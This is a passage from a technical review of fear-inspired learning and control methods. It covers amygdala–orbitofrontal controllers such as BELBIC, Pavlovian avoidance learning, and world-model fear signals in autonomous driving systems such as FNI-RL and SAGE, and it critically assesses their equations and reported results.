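Because all cues share one prediction, the model learns little about a cue that adds no new information, an effect known as blocking. In Morén's test, the model first learned that one cue predicted the reinforcer. When a second cue then appeared alongside it, the second cue's amygdala weight stayed at its starting value of 0.1. Blocking is efficient, but it removes a useful backup. If the first cue came from a robot's camera and the second from its laser rangefinder, the rangefinder would trigger almost no alarm if the camera later failed.

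The model also cannot learn that two harmless things are dangerous together. Morén's example is a driver who need not react strongly to just a moving car or just a child playing in the street, but must when both are present. The response is a weighted sum of the cues, so any weights that produce a strong response to the pair also produce a response to at least one of the cues alone. In simulation, the pair did cause a stronger response than either cue alone, but only because the inhibition kept fading and returning between trials. A later version in the thesis handles the task by adding a model of the hippocampus, a brain region that represents context.

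### From emotional response to control command

Morén recommends connecting the model to an instrumental learner such as Q-learning, which would use E as a reinforcing signal to learn what to do. BELBIC omits this learner and sends E directly to the machine as the control command, so the "emotional response" might be the voltage applied to a motor.

The designer therefore has to choose two signals. One is the sensory input, SI, which takes the place of the cue. The other is the emotional signal, ES, which takes the place of the reinforcer. Shahmirzadi uses

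SI = K₁y + K₂ (dy/dt)

ES = K₃e + K₄u

Here y is the machine's measured output, such as a submarine's depth, and e is the tracking error, the gap between the output and its target. The command is u, and the designer sets the weights K₁ to K₄. The emotional signal combines error and control effort because an engineer usually wants both to be small. Other signals are possible, and Shahmirzadi considers this flexibility an advantage because the choice of signal implicitly sets the controller's objectives.

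A short calculation shows what the finished controller does. Learning moves the model's output towards the emotional signal. When the two are equal, u = K₃e + K₄u, and so

u = K₃e / (1 − K₄)

provided that K₄ is not 1. This is proportional control, in which the command is a fixed multiple of the error. What BELBIC adds is its behaviour while the weights are still changing. Shahmirzadi accordingly describes it as a nonlinear, adaptive version of a proportional–derivative controller, a standard type that responds to a signal and to its rate of change.

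The move to engineering also weakens the one-way memory, because a tracking error can be positive or negative, but the amygdala's learning rule can only increase its weight. Shahmirzadi tested this by switching the emotional signal from 1 to −1, noting that negative values might stand for fear or stress. The output followed the signal down, but the amygdala weight did not change. The drop came entirely from the orbitofrontal weight, which is reversible. So if a designer represents harm as a negative number, as is normal in reinforcement learning, the model's permanent memory, the amygdala weight, does not store it.

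The sensory input can also be negative, for instance when a machine moves quickly back towards zero. The amygdala rule multiplies the change in V by the input, so a negative input makes the "one-way" weight fall. The weight is permanent only if the designer keeps all inputs at or above zero.

### Results against standard controllers

Amygdala–orbitofrontal controllers are usually compared with a PID controller, the standard controller in industry. A PID controller's command is a weighted sum of the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Shahmirzadi compared the two controllers under three conditions in a simulation of a submarine that had to reach a set depth. Overshoot is how far the submarine goes past that depth, and settling time is how long it takes to reach that depth and stay near it, in the simulation's time units.

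| Condition | Controller | Overshoot | Settling time | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original submarine | BELBIC | 5.15% | 0.40 | 0.00% |
| | PID | 9.50% | 1.8 | 0.08% |
| Changed submarine dynamics | BELBIC | 5.15% | 0.93 | −1.65% |
| | PID | 11.26% | 4.10 | −6.63% |
| Disturbance added to the command | BELBIC | 9.27% | 0.51 | 1.92% |
| | PID | 15.66% | 1.68 | 9.95% |

BELBIC outperforms the PID controller on every measure, but the PID controller looks badly tuned. In a stable system with a fixed target, the PID controller's accumulated-error term keeps adjusting the command until the error is gone. Its final error of 6.63% on the changed submarine means that this term was very weak or that the error was measured too early. On the original submarine, BELBIC also reached the target depth about 13 times as fast, with a rise time of 0.02 against 0.26 for the PID controller. Such speed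 normally requires much stronger commands, and the comparison does not measure control effort.

Other simulations in the thesis gave similar results. On a one-jointed robot arm, a three-second disturbance barely moved the arm under BELBIC but moved it more under PID. On a gas turbine with two linked outputs, BELBIC was faster but caused small oscillations at the start.

*A Fast Model Free Intelligent Controller Based on Fused Emotions* moved from simulation to a real overhead crane in a laboratory. It combined several BELBICs to pursue different objectives at once, and achieved good control after a short training time without a mathematical model of the crane. The method's main practical attraction is that it needs few calculations and no model of the machine, which suits equipment that is expensive to analyse. However, the controller's first mistake could still be serious, even if training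 is short.

### Stability

A control loop is stable if its errors stay bounded or die away. Shahmirzadi studied BELBIC's stability numerically, by dividing the possible states into small cells and tracing where each one led. A version with only the amygdala part and a learning rate of 0.8 was stable from some starting states and unstable from others. The stable region also depended on the learning rates and the designer's weights. A successful test run is therefore weak evidence of how the machine will behave after a large disturbance moves it to a different state.

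Rubio Scola, Garcia Carrillo and Hespanha (2023), in *Limbic system-inspired performance-guaranteed control for nonlinear multi-agent systems with uncertainties*, proved an error bound for a modified design. They point out that earlier controllers with such proofs altered the brain model, for example by removing the thalamic input. Their design keeps that input and the one-way amygdala weights.

This design instead uses the amygdala and orbitofrontal weights to estimate the unknown parts of the machine's equations, which are needed to calculate a command that cancels its unwanted behaviour. A conventional feedback term corrects for what the estimates miss. The sensory inputs are bell-shaped functions of the error, which are always positive, so a negative input can never push an amygdala weight down.

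The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a single quantity that combines the tracking error with the errors in the weights. By showing how fast this quantity can grow, Rubio Scola and colleagues derive a limit of the form

total squared tracking error ≤ starting errors + ρ² × total squared disturbance

where ρ is a number that the designer chooses. If the total disturbance is finite, the tracking error eventually goes to zero.

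The proof assumes that the machine's state stays within known bounds, so it cannot show that the machine will never leave a safe region. The one-way rule should make the model cautious by making its memory permanent, but it also loosens the guarantee. Amygdala weights that are too high cannot come down, and the proof treats part of the resulting estimation error as disturbance.

### Whether this is danger avoidance

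In most of these applications, the emotional signal contains no information about danger. The submarine's signal depends on its distance from the target depth and on the size of the command. On a dive to 300 metres, a 5.15% overshoot takes the submarine about 15 metres too deep, and the signal is the same whether or not the hull can withstand the extra pressure. A designer could add a term that grows near the hull's limit, but that would be an ordinary hand-written penalty.

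In Shahmirzadi's thesis, the test that comes closest to a real catastrophe is preventing a simulated articulated lorry from rolling over. Such vehicles can tip at as little as 60% of the threshold for a similar rigid vehicle. The thesis compares BELBIC with sliding-mode control, a standard robust method, during braking, acceleration and cornering. The task suits a fear module, but the controller's only information about rollover is what the designer puts into its signals.

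Even when a system avoids collisions, its amygdala model may play no part in avoiding them. Rubio Scola and colleagues simulated seven flexible robot arms that had to move together and avoid an obstacle that appeared after 30 seconds. A separate flocking algorithm kept the arms apart and away from the obstacle, while the limbic network made each arm follow that algorithm's commands more accurately. Similarly, *Brain-Inspired Modelling and Decision-making for Human-Like Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (2022) uses an amygdala–prefrontal circuit for accurate tracking control.

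Recent work also treats the circuit as general-purpose. *Bio-inspired Microgrid Management based on Brain's Sensorimotor Gating* (2025) calls these controllers widely used and describes how one would regulate the frequency of a microgrid, a small local electricity network. The amygdala part supplies a quick correction, and the orbitofrontal part reduces that correction when it is too large. The paper then turns to a different brain mechanism, sensorimotor gating, which filters stimuli before they trigger a response. *Design an Ontology for Cognitive Business Strategy Based on Customer Satisfaction* (2025) applies the model to business strategy, and it too describes the learned connections as permanent. These applications suggest that the model is a general method of learning from a signal, and that it represents fear only if the signal measures harm.

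A designer could build a fear module from the model by returning to Morén's two-stage plan. The reinforcer would be a positive number for harm, and a Q-learner would subtract the response E from the value of its actions, much as intrinsic fear subtracts its fear score. The designer would then have to decide how much inhibition to allow. With the orbitofrontal part in place, enough harmless encounters with a cue would cancel the response. Morén also considered the model with that part disabled. It could still learn to predict harm but could never stop responding to a cue that had become safe.

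## Pavlovian fear that biases action directly

Intrinsic fear steers an agent by lowering its Q-values. A fear signal can also bias the choice of action directly, without changing those values, as a Pavlovian response does. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, by Mahajan and colleagues, uses this approach in a method called Pavlovian avoidance learning, which combines an ordinary Q-learner with a separate estimate of future pain. A weight, ω, sets how strongly that estimate favours withdrawal, and ω rises and falls with how surprising recent outcomes have been.

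### Where the mixing rule comes from

The rule for combining the two systems predates the fear model. Dayan, Niv and colleagues devised it in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (2006) to explain why animals persist in actions that lose them food. If a key lights up just before food arrives, a pigeon starts to peck the key, even though the food comes whether it pecks or not. In a 1969 experiment, pecking the lit key cancelled the food. The pigeons pecked less often but did not stop, so they ate less than they could have. A Q-learner would learn not to peck, because pecking never brings food.

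Dayan and colleagues gave each action a score. Waiting gets only an instrumental part, while pecking also gets a share of v, the average reward that follows the light:

score(wait) = (1 − ω) · Q(wait)

score(peck) = (1 − ω) · Q(peck) + ω · v

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1. The standard softmax rule then makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(score/τ), where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is.

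With enough experience, Q(wait) approaches 1 and Q(peck) approaches 0. At a temperature of 0.2, the simulated pigeon then waits on about 95% of trials if ω is 0.2, but on fewer than 40% if ω is 0.8. It never stops waiting altogether, because it gets no food when it pecks, which lowers v and weakens the urge to peck.

The same rule can make an agent move in the wrong direction. In a maze of 8 by 12 cells, Dayan and colleagues placed food behind a fence and, elsewhere, a light that the agent associated with food. The agent still walked to the food when ω was small, but when ω was large it went to the light first from almost anywhere in the maze.

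They expected ω to be fairly high by default, since evolution has presumably tested Pavlovian responses over many generations. Some control process would have to lower it when the response did not suit the task. They also suggested that an animal might infer ω from each system's uncertainty, and Mahajan and colleagues developed a version of this idea for fear.

### How Pavlovian avoidance learning works

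The fear model replaces attraction to reward with withdrawal from pain. At each step, the agent receives a reward R, which can be negative. The Pavlovian system keeps only the painful part, as a positive number:

p = −min(R, 0)

From this it learns Vₚ(s), the total discounted pain to expect from state s onwards:

Vₚ(s) ← Vₚ(s) + α [p + γVₚ(s′) − Vₚ(s)]

This value describes the state as a whole and contains no information about which action leads to the pain. The instrumental system is ordinary Q-learning on the full reward R, including the pain. The agent then scores its actions as follows:

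ρ(s, a) = (1 − ω) Q(s, a) + ω Vₚ(s) if a is a withdrawal action

ρ(s, a) = (1 − ω) Q(s, a) for any other action

Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The bonus must go to only some actions, because the same bonus added to every action would cancel out.

Suppose that going forward has a Q-value of 0.6, withdrawing has a Q-value of 0.5, and the expected pain in the state is 0.3. Without fear, the agent usually goes forward. The preference reverses once ω passes 0.25:

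| ω | Score for going forward | Score for withdrawing | Probability of withdrawing at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 35% |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 73% |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 93% |

The agent counts pain twice, once in the Q-values and again in the bonus. Mahajan and colleagues accept that a single learner with a higher sensitivity to punishment might behave similarly. The bonus also depends on how much pain the agent predicts in a state, not on how much of it withdrawing would prevent, so the agent favours withdrawal even when it leads nowhere safer.

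Besides making the agent more cautious, a high ω makes its choices more random wherever it expects no pain, because the rule multiplies every Q-value by 1 − ω and so shrinks the differences between them. In the simulations, the temperature falls to about 0.04 by the thousandth episode. Without fear, a Q-value advantage of 0.1 then gives odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the better action, but when ω is 0.9 the odds are only 1.3 to 1.

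Keeping fear out of the Q-values makes it easier to remove. If ω falls to zero, the agent immediately goes back to choosing by its Q-values. With intrinsic fear, the penalty is part of the Q-values, so the Q-network has to relearn them to remove the fear.

Harmless visits reduce Vₚ, the fear memory that Mahajan and colleagues call "un-erasable", but rewards of any size do not, because the formula for p discards positive values. With the learning rate of 0.1 used in the simulations, and no pain expected in the next state, each harmless visit reduces Vₚ by a tenth, so seven visits roughly halve it. The amygdala weight in Morén's model, by contrast, never falls during harmless trials.

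### Fear that depends on surprise

A fixed ω makes the agent equally fearful on its first day and its thousandth. Mahajan and colleagues instead tie ω to the size of the Q-learner's recent prediction errors, δ. The agent keeps a running average of their absolute values, Ω, then scales it and caps the result at 1:

Ω ← (1 − α_Ω α) Ω + α_Ω α |δ|

ω = min(κΩ, 1)

Psychologists call this kind of average the Pearce–Hall associability. Mahajan and colleagues chose it because it is easy to compute and because earlier studies of fear learning had linked it to skin conductance and activity in the amygdala. The parameter α_Ω controls how quickly the average changes, and κ converts it into a weight. In the main simulation, α_Ω is 0.6 and κ is 6.5. With a learning rate α of 0.1, each new error contributes 6% of its size to the average.

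Both Ω and Vₚ start at zero, so the agent has no fear before its first painful experience. A first painful step, with a reward of −0.1, raises ω to about 0.04. Reaching the goal for the first time, with a reward of 1, adds about 0.39. The rule ignores the sign of the error, so reaching the goal increases the weight on fear ten times as much as the painful step does.

Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that the average also cannot separate different kinds of uncertainty. Prediction errors occur when a place is unfamiliar, when its dangers have changed, and when outcomes are random. More exploration helps only with unfamiliarity. In a permanently unreliable world, ω stays high even after the agent has learned everything it can.

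Rare disasters cause the opposite problem. A single crash produces one large error, but if nothing surprising follows, Ω halves about every 11 updates. The agent may still have a record of the crash in Vₚ but give it hardly any weight. The rule therefore seems better suited to frequent, minor pain than to the catastrophes that intrinsic fear targets.

It is unclear whether fear should depend on predictability. If pain comes every time, whatever the agent does, it causes no prediction errors and ω falls. But the instrumental system can't help, because the agent has no control over the outcome. Mahajan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ligneul and others suggesting that controllability, rather than predictability, may determine which system dominates.

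### Results in grid worlds

In the main simulation, the agent crosses a grid from the top-right corner to a goal in the bottom-left. The goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while each painful cell gives −0.1. Moves go in the intended direction 90% of the time and slip sideways the other 10%. Each agent learned for 1,000 episodes, and Mahajan and colleagues averaged the results over 10 runs. They measured safety by the total pain during learning and efficiency by the total number of steps.

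Among agents with a fixed ω, those with a higher ω, and so more fear, accumulated less pain but took more steps, up to ω = 0.5. At 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures because it kept getting lost on the way to the goal. Episodes ended only when it reached the goal, so the extra steps also added pain.

The agent with a flexible ω incurred almost as little pain as the agent with ω fixed at 0.5 and took far fewer steps. Its ω was highest early in learning and settled at about 0.42. The random slips kept causing prediction errors, which kept ω above zero.

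This result is promising, but the comparison favours the flexible agent. Its ω ended at 0.42, while the only fixed values tested were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A fixed value of 0.4 might have performed nearly as well. Mahajan and colleagues also searched for the best κ and α_Ω in each environment, using a score that rewards low pain and few steps. They claim only that some settings ease the trade-off, and they show that settings close to the chosen ones also work. Still, if a robot must avoid even one accident, its designer would have no earlier runs for tuning these settings.

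The withdrawal actions raise a bigger problem. Mahajan and colleagues determined the withdrawal action for each cell by first training a policy in the same grid, with punishments only and random starting points. They treat the result as a stand-in for what evolution would supply. But evolution could give an animal only a general tendency, such as backing away from pain, whereas this training teaches the agent how to leave the painful parts of one particular map. The ordinary Q-learner had no such training, so some of the reduction in pain may come from prior knowledge of the grid and not from the way the agent combines fear with reward.

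Further simulations make a better case for flexibility. In one, the goal moved to the opposite bottom corner at episode 500. The flexible agent found it efficiently, while the agent with ω fixed at 0.5 adapted poorly. Mahajan and colleagues also tested three other environments:

- a grid with three routes to the goal, which differed in how painful they were
- a grid with a moving predator, where a collision cost 1 point and ended the episode
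- a maze in which bumping into a wall cost 0.1

The best fixed ω differed between environments. Tuned flexible agents handled the trade-off well in all of them, although they too were tuned separately for each one. In the three-route grid, raising a fixed ω made the agent safer only up to 0.7. Above that, the agent spent much of its time on the longest, painless route, and its pain and step counts could both rise.

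In the most extreme case, fear kept the agent in pain. Mahajan and colleagues added an "immobilise" action to a small grid where staying put hurt and moving towards the goal would end the pain. They intended this to model chronic pain, in which people may avoid the movement that would help them recover. With a constant ω, the agent struggled to leave the painful state. With a flexible ω, it overcame its fear and reached the goal. The result illustrates how a fixed Pavlovian response can make a danger worse when the right action is to move through it.

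### When fear gives up the larger reward

In a T-shaped maze, a lasting memory of pain led agents to forgo a larger reward. The left arm leads to a reward of 0.1 and the right arm to a reward of 1, but the path to the right passes through painful cells that subtract at least 0.5 in total. Mahajan and colleagues calculate that the right arm is marginally better after discounting. The purely instrumental agent reached the two goals about equally often, and as ω increased, agents chose the smaller reward more often.

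Fear also stopped the agents from learning how valuable the right arm was. An agent that avoids this arm rarely reaches the large reward, so the high value of that goal hardly spreads back to the cells before it, and the resulting Q-values make avoidance appear justified.

Mahajan and colleagues consider the avoidance useful because it loosely limits how much harm the agent accepts for later gains. Whether this is an advantage depends on what the pain represents. If 0.5 points of pain stand for damage that the reward cannot repair, the agent is right to turn left, but then the reward function understates the harm, and a larger penalty would correct it. If the points measure the harm accurately, the fearful agent is making a worse choice. The maze has no lasting damage or death, so it doesn't test whether fear protects an agent from either.

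### The virtual-reality experiment

Mahajan and colleagues then tested whether people's fear also varies with uncertainty. They recruited 30 adults and analysed data from 28. In virtual reality, each participant faced 240 jellyfish in four colours, one at a time, and had to either touch each one or pull their hand back. The wrong choice usually brought a painful electric shock, set at 80% of the highest intensity the participant was willing to tolerate throughout the experiment.

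One colour was safer to touch, and another was safer to avoid. For these two, the correct action led to a shock 20% of the time and the wrong one 80%. The other two colours gave a shock on half of the trials in the first part of the experiment, whatever the participant did. In the second part, they followed the same rules as the first pair. Uncertainty therefore fell halfway through, and the model predicts that the bias towards withdrawal falls with it.

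Participants received 89 shocks on average. Random choices would have brought about 120, and a player who knew every rule from the start would have received about 66. People therefore learned the task reasonably well, but the direct tests of a Pavlovian bias were inconclusive:

| Prediction | p-value |
|---|---|
| People withdraw too often while outcomes are uncertain | 0.0504 |
| This bias in choices shrinks as uncertainty falls | 0.76 |
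| People withdraw faster than they approach while outcomes are uncertain | 0.088 |
| This difference in speed shrinks as uncertainty falls | 0.15 |

None of these results is significant at the 0.05 level, and the predictions about falling uncertainty, which are specific to the flexible model, have the least support. The clearest effect was in the opposite direction. Participants touched the jellyfish significantly more often than they withdrew (p = 0.0004). Mahajan and colleagues attribute the null results to noisy measures, which cannot distinguish fearful withdrawals from random ones or account for this general tendency to approach.

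They therefore fitted four models to the data and compared their leave-one-out information criterion (LOOIC), which estimates how well a model predicts data it has not seen. Lower values are better. For the choices, the values also convert into the average probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to what people actually did:

| Model | LOOIC for choices | Average probability of the actual choice | LOOIC for choices and reaction times |
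|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental learning only | 8,201.5 | 54.3% | 12,539.1 |
| With a constant bias towards one action | 7,960.0 | 55.3% | 12,303.0 |
| With that bias and a fixed ω | 7,947.8 | 55.4% | 12,296.4 |
| With that bias and a flexible ω | 7,863.8 | 55.7% | 12,205.5 |

The flexible model fits best on both measures, but only slightly. Replacing the fixed ω with a flexible one raised the average probability by about a third of a percentage point, though even a small advantage can be reliable over 6,720 choices. Most of the total improvement came from the constant bias, which has nothing to do with learned fear.

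The design also leaves other explanations open because uncertainty only decreased. A bias that faded with practice, or as participants got used to the shocks, would produce a similar pattern. Mahajan and colleagues agree that a stricter test would include cues that become less predictable over time. Their experiment also cannot separate the effects of unpredictability and lack of control, since the uncertain jellyfish had both. They recorded brain activity, muscle activity and skin conductance, but movement corrupted the signals too badly to analyze reliably, so the study has no independent measure of fear.

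A smaller experiment put 16 people in a virtual version of the three-route grid, with a 75% chance of a shock in the painful areas. It examined the trade-off between pain and steps but did not test the flexible rule. In their assessment of *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, the editors of *eLife* called its conclusion about safe exploration convincing. That judgment is reasonable for what the simulated agents can do when tuned, but the evidence that people adjust fear in this way is much weaker.

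### Pavlovian cues for navigation

Two papers from the University of Bologna and Italy's National Research Council apply Pavlovian biases to teams of autonomous agents such as drones. Both simulate four agents that search a grid of 24 by 36 one-metre cells for a radio beacon. The agents succeed when their combined measurements are expected to locate the beacon accurately enough. Doorways and windows, called gates, act as attractive cues because they can lead to a clear line of sight. Areas without GPS act as aversive cues because an agent's estimate of its own position there has a standard error of 10 metres in each direction.

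In *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 5 points for entering a gate and took away 5 for entering an area without GPS. They compared four designs over 2,400 episodes and 60 runs: a plain Q-learner, a Q-learner with the Pavlovian bias, and a version of each that also planned with a learned model of the grid. The biased agents reached a good policy much earlier than the plain ones. In the example routes, they also stayed farther from the areas without GPS. The design with both the bias and planning learned fastest.

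Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, give the rule in more detail. They add a bias g to each action's Q-value before applying softmax:

ρ(s, a) = Q(s, a) + β g(s, a)

- g = |V(s)| if the action takes the agent into a gate from a place without a line of sight
- g = −|V(s)| if the action takes the agent into an area without GPS
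- g = 0 otherwise

V(s) is a learned estimate of the total future reward from the current state, and β is fixed at 1. Shan and colleagues set the cue rewards at +8 and −8, the collision penalty at 1.2, and the reward for completing the mission at 100. They trained agents for 1,200 episodes and averaged the results over 40 runs. The design with both the bias and planning again learned fastest, settling after around 200 episodes. In the example routes, agents without the bias passed along the edge of the area without GPS, while biased agents turned away well before it.

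The bias also made the agents rely less on planning. An arbitration rule gave more weight to whichever system, Q-learning or planning, had recently made more reliable predictions. Planning came to dominate in agents without the bias, but its weight settled at a lower level in agents with it. Shan and colleagues attribute this to the Q-learner having fewer unexpected outcomes once it avoided the uncertain areas.

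This design shares the vocabulary of Pavlovian avoidance learning but lacks its main feature, a separate memory of punishment. V(s) includes every kind of reward, even the 100 points for finding the beacon. Near the beacon, V(s) is large, so the agent strongly avoids a neighbouring cell without GPS, but it responds much less to the same hazard in a less promising location. Because the design uses the absolute value of V(s), a very bad state and a very good one also produce equally strong biases.

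Shan and colleagues also assume that earlier processing has mapped the gates and that the agents have already linked each cue to its outcome, so the agents do not have to discover what the cues mean. The rule then checks whether a move would enter a marked cell. Once |V(s)| reaches 5, the bias alone cuts the odds of entering an area without GPS by a factor of about 60 at the starting temperature of 1.2, and by far more as the temperature falls. The rule works much like a shield drawn on a map, except that it discourages moves without strictly blocking them.

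Both papers mainly measure how many steps the agents need to finish the mission, and they support their claims about safer routes with example trajectories. Counts of collisions and of entries into areas without GPS would be stronger evidence. The choice of hazard also matters, because Shan and colleagues' penalty for entering an area without GPS is more than six times their penalty for a collision, and the Pavlovian bias does not respond to obstacles. β is constant, so the weight on the bias does not change with the size of recent errors or any other measure of uncertainty. The faster learning is therefore not evidence for the flexible rule that Mahajan and colleagues proposed.

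## Fear predicted from imagined futures in autonomous driving

The fear signals in the previous designs respond to the agent's present situation, either a state that resembles those before an earlier crash or a marked cell on a map. A world model extends fear to situations the agent has not yet reached. It is a learned simulator that predicts the next state and its cost from the current state and action. The agent can run it several steps ahead to predict a crash and avoid it.

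Most of this work concerns driving, where vehicles move fairly predictably and a few seconds' warning is often enough. Three notable systems are FNI-RL, which trains a driver against an imaginary opponent; SAGE, which hands control to an expert when predicted danger is high; and Brain-SAD, which switches to an emergency policy.

### How an agent computes fear of an imagined crash

Suppose an automated car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, and its policy proposes to go. The world model predicts where every vehicle will be a moment later and how likely a collision is. The policy picks an action for that predicted state, the model predicts the next state, and this repeats for a fixed number of steps. If the predicted paths cross at the fourth step, the fear signal rises before the car has moved.

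The number of imagined steps determines how early the warning comes, much as the fear radius does in intrinsic fear. At ten steps per second, a ten-step horizon gives one second of warning. A longer horizon gives an earlier warning, but errors accumulate because each prediction builds on the last.

A world model can also combine facts that the agent learned separately. If it has learned how buses pull out and what happens when two vehicles collide, it may predict a collision with a bus even though the agent has never hit one. It predicts different futures for different actions too, such as braking and accelerating from the same state. But it still learns what is dangerous from recorded experience, so a model trained on data without any collisions has no examples of what causes them.

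Predictions are least reliable where data are scarce, so SAGE and Brain-SAD both add a measure of uncertainty to the predicted cost. Their basic formula is the same:

F = β ĉ + (1 − β) σ̂

Here ĉ is the predicted probability of a collision or other violation, σ̂ is the model's uncertainty on a comparable scale, and β, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight. With β at 0.5, a familiar situation with a 60% chance of a crash and an uncertainty of 0.2 gets a fear score of 0.4. An unfamiliar situation with a 20% chance and an uncertainty of 0.6 gets the same score, so the score is a warning level and not a probability of catastrophe.

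Both systems estimate uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task. Networks that agree on familiar inputs tend to disagree on unfamiliar ones, so their disagreement can reveal what the model doesn't know. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, which presents SAGE, describes σ̂ as this kind of uncertainty. Its formula, however, averages the spread that each network predicts around its own forecast:

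σ̂ = (1/N) (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_N)

This average ignores disagreement between the networks. If half of them predict a gap of 5 metres to the next car and half predict 25 metres, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the formula returns 1 metre, even though the forecasts are 20 metres apart. The networks may still predict wider spreads in strange situations, but the formula doesn't ensure this. A safer measure would add the variation between the networks' forecasts.

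### FNI-RL: training against an imagined opponent

He, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced FNI-RL in *Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* as a model of the amygdala's role in defensive behaviour. The system combines constrained reinforcement learning with what they call adversarial imagination. It has two agents, which Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, call the protagonist and the adversary. The protagonist drives, and its task is a CMDP with fear as the cost, so its expected total fear must stay below a fixed bound. The adversary tries to maximise the protagonist's fear by disturbing its driving. At each step, the system combines the two agents' preferences to select an action.

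The adversary helps reveal plans that are safe only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a left turn takes 3 seconds and the gap in traffic lasts 3.5. The model predicts no collision if the car executes the turn perfectly, but if the adversary delays the car by a second, the paths meet and the predicted fear rises. To keep its fear under the bound, the protagonist has to wait for a larger gap. The method thus produces a safety margin without a rule that sets its size, although the designer still has to choose the bound and how strongly the adversary can interfere.

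TMIS-Turbo's *FNI-RL*, the project's code page, lists five tasks in SUMO, a traffic simulator. Four take place at junctions without traffic lights: two left turns, a right turn and a crossing. The fifth is a long route through mixed traffic. Across several safety-critical scenarios, He and colleagues found that FNI-RL outperformed the other learning agents and drove about as well as 30 certified human drivers. In one scenario, where a vehicle suddenly cut into the lane, it avoided collisions better than the human drivers, according to *'Fearful' self-driving cars are safer on the road* (2024), an article from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, where the team worked.

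The comparison with people shows that the agent can handle staged emergencies. It is weaker evidence about ordinary driving, where serious conflicts are rare and a cautious driver may avoid most of them well in advance. Quick reactions also help in a sudden cut-in, and software can react faster than a person with or without a fear signal. The comparison with other learning agents is therefore more informative about the method. Later studies by other teams provide some of the clearest figures for that comparison.

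### SAGE: fear as a reason to ask for help

SAGE (self-aware guided exploration) uses fear to decide when a driving agent should hand control to an expert. It is meant for a policy that already drives reasonably well but has to adapt to new roads or rare hazards. The expert, which can be a person, a hand-written controller or another trained policy, takes over when fear exceeds a threshold, and the agent later learns from what the expert did.

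An earlier system combined two of SAGE's components. In *“Feariosity”-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation*, Hu, Mo and colleagues (2025) drew on research suggesting that the brain balances fear against curiosity while exploring. They applied the idea to ground vehicles, aiming to make learning safer and less dependent on large amounts of data.

In SAGE, "curiosity" is the size of the world model's latest error, meaning the distance between the state it predicted and the state that followed. Many exploration methods reward an agent for finding such surprises. SAGE uses them to make the agent more cautious, by lowering the threshold for a handover:

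τ = τ_max − ρ(C) (τ_max − τ_min)

C is the prediction error, and ρ rescales it using a running average of recent errors. If ρ lies between 0 and 1, the threshold stays between τ_min and τ_max. With limits of 0.3 and 0.7, for example, an agent with a fear score of 0.4 keeps control in familiar surroundings, where the threshold is 0.7. It hands over control once ρ exceeds 0.75, because the threshold then falls below 0.4.

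Mahajan and colleagues' Pavlovian agent uses surprise in a similar way, since its prediction errors increase the weight on withdrawal. SAGE's errors concern the next state, not the reward, so an unexpectedly large reward does not make it more fearful. SAGE can measure the error only after taking a step, so it detects the model's mistakes after the fact and relies on the fear score to predict danger. The running average may also hide lasting novelty, because a large error soon counts as normal if every step is surprising.

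Once the expert has control, it keeps it for a short period, so that a brief dip in fear doesn't cause rapid switching back and forth. SAGE records both the expert's action and the one the agent would have taken. It then trains the agent to imitate the expert, giving each example the weight

w = exp(Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, agent's action))

If the two Q-values are equal, the weight is 1. If the expert's action has a Q-value one point higher, the weight is about 2.7, and if it is one point lower, the weight is about 0.37. The agent can therefore move away from the expert's choices when it finds a better action. However, the Q-values come from the agent's own network, which may be least accurate in the situations that caused the handover.

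Fear also shapes learning while the agent is in control. SAGE uses the Lagrangian method to keep the policy's average fear below a target F₀, with the fear factor λ as the multiplier. Limiting the average still allows brief moments of high fear, which the handover rule covers. For example, with a target of 0.2, an agent could spend 5% of its time at a fear score of 0.9 and the rest at 0.1, for an average of 0.14.

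### What happened in the simulated driving tests

The largest test used 500 short traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains recordings of real traffic. In the normal version, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. In the adversarial version, a generator changes their paths to produce dangerous encounters, such as sudden cut-ins. SAGE and three other methods trained on 400 scenes and then drove in the remaining 100. The results are averages over five training runs:

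| Method | Collisions, normal scenes | Collisions, adversarial scenes | Success, adversarial scenes | Average speed, adversarial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | 21.2% | 43.8% | 46.8% | 8.38 m/s |
| TD3 | 20.6% | 46.6% | 44.0% | 8.52 m/s |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% | 63.8% | 8.07 m/s |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% | 79.6% | 7.94 m/s |

SAC and TD3 are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. SAGE had less than a third as many collisions as SAC in the adversarial scenes and drove only about 5% slower, so its lower collision rate did not come from driving very slowly. Its advantage also held in scenes it had not trained on. In the adversarial training scenes, the collision rates were 9.1% for SAGE, 24.7% for FNI-RL and 39.2% for SAC, and all three rates rose by four or five percentage points in the new scenes.

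None of these agents would be safe on a road, since even SAGE collided in about one in eleven normal scenes. Some of those crashes may be artefacts, because a replayed car follows its recorded path and cannot brake for an agent that drives differently from the original driver.

The comparison between SAGE and the other methods is also uneven because only SAGE had an expert during training. The benefit of fear therefore cannot be separated from that of good demonstrations. Testing a version that called the expert at random moments or fixed intervals would have shown whether the fear signal identified useful moments to call.

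A second problem is that the expert in the Waymo test was another policy, trained to convergence by standard reinforcement learning. That policy presumably crashed many times during its own training. If so, SAGE's training was safer partly because the expert had already crashed while learning. A full count would include both agents' collisions and the extra training time.

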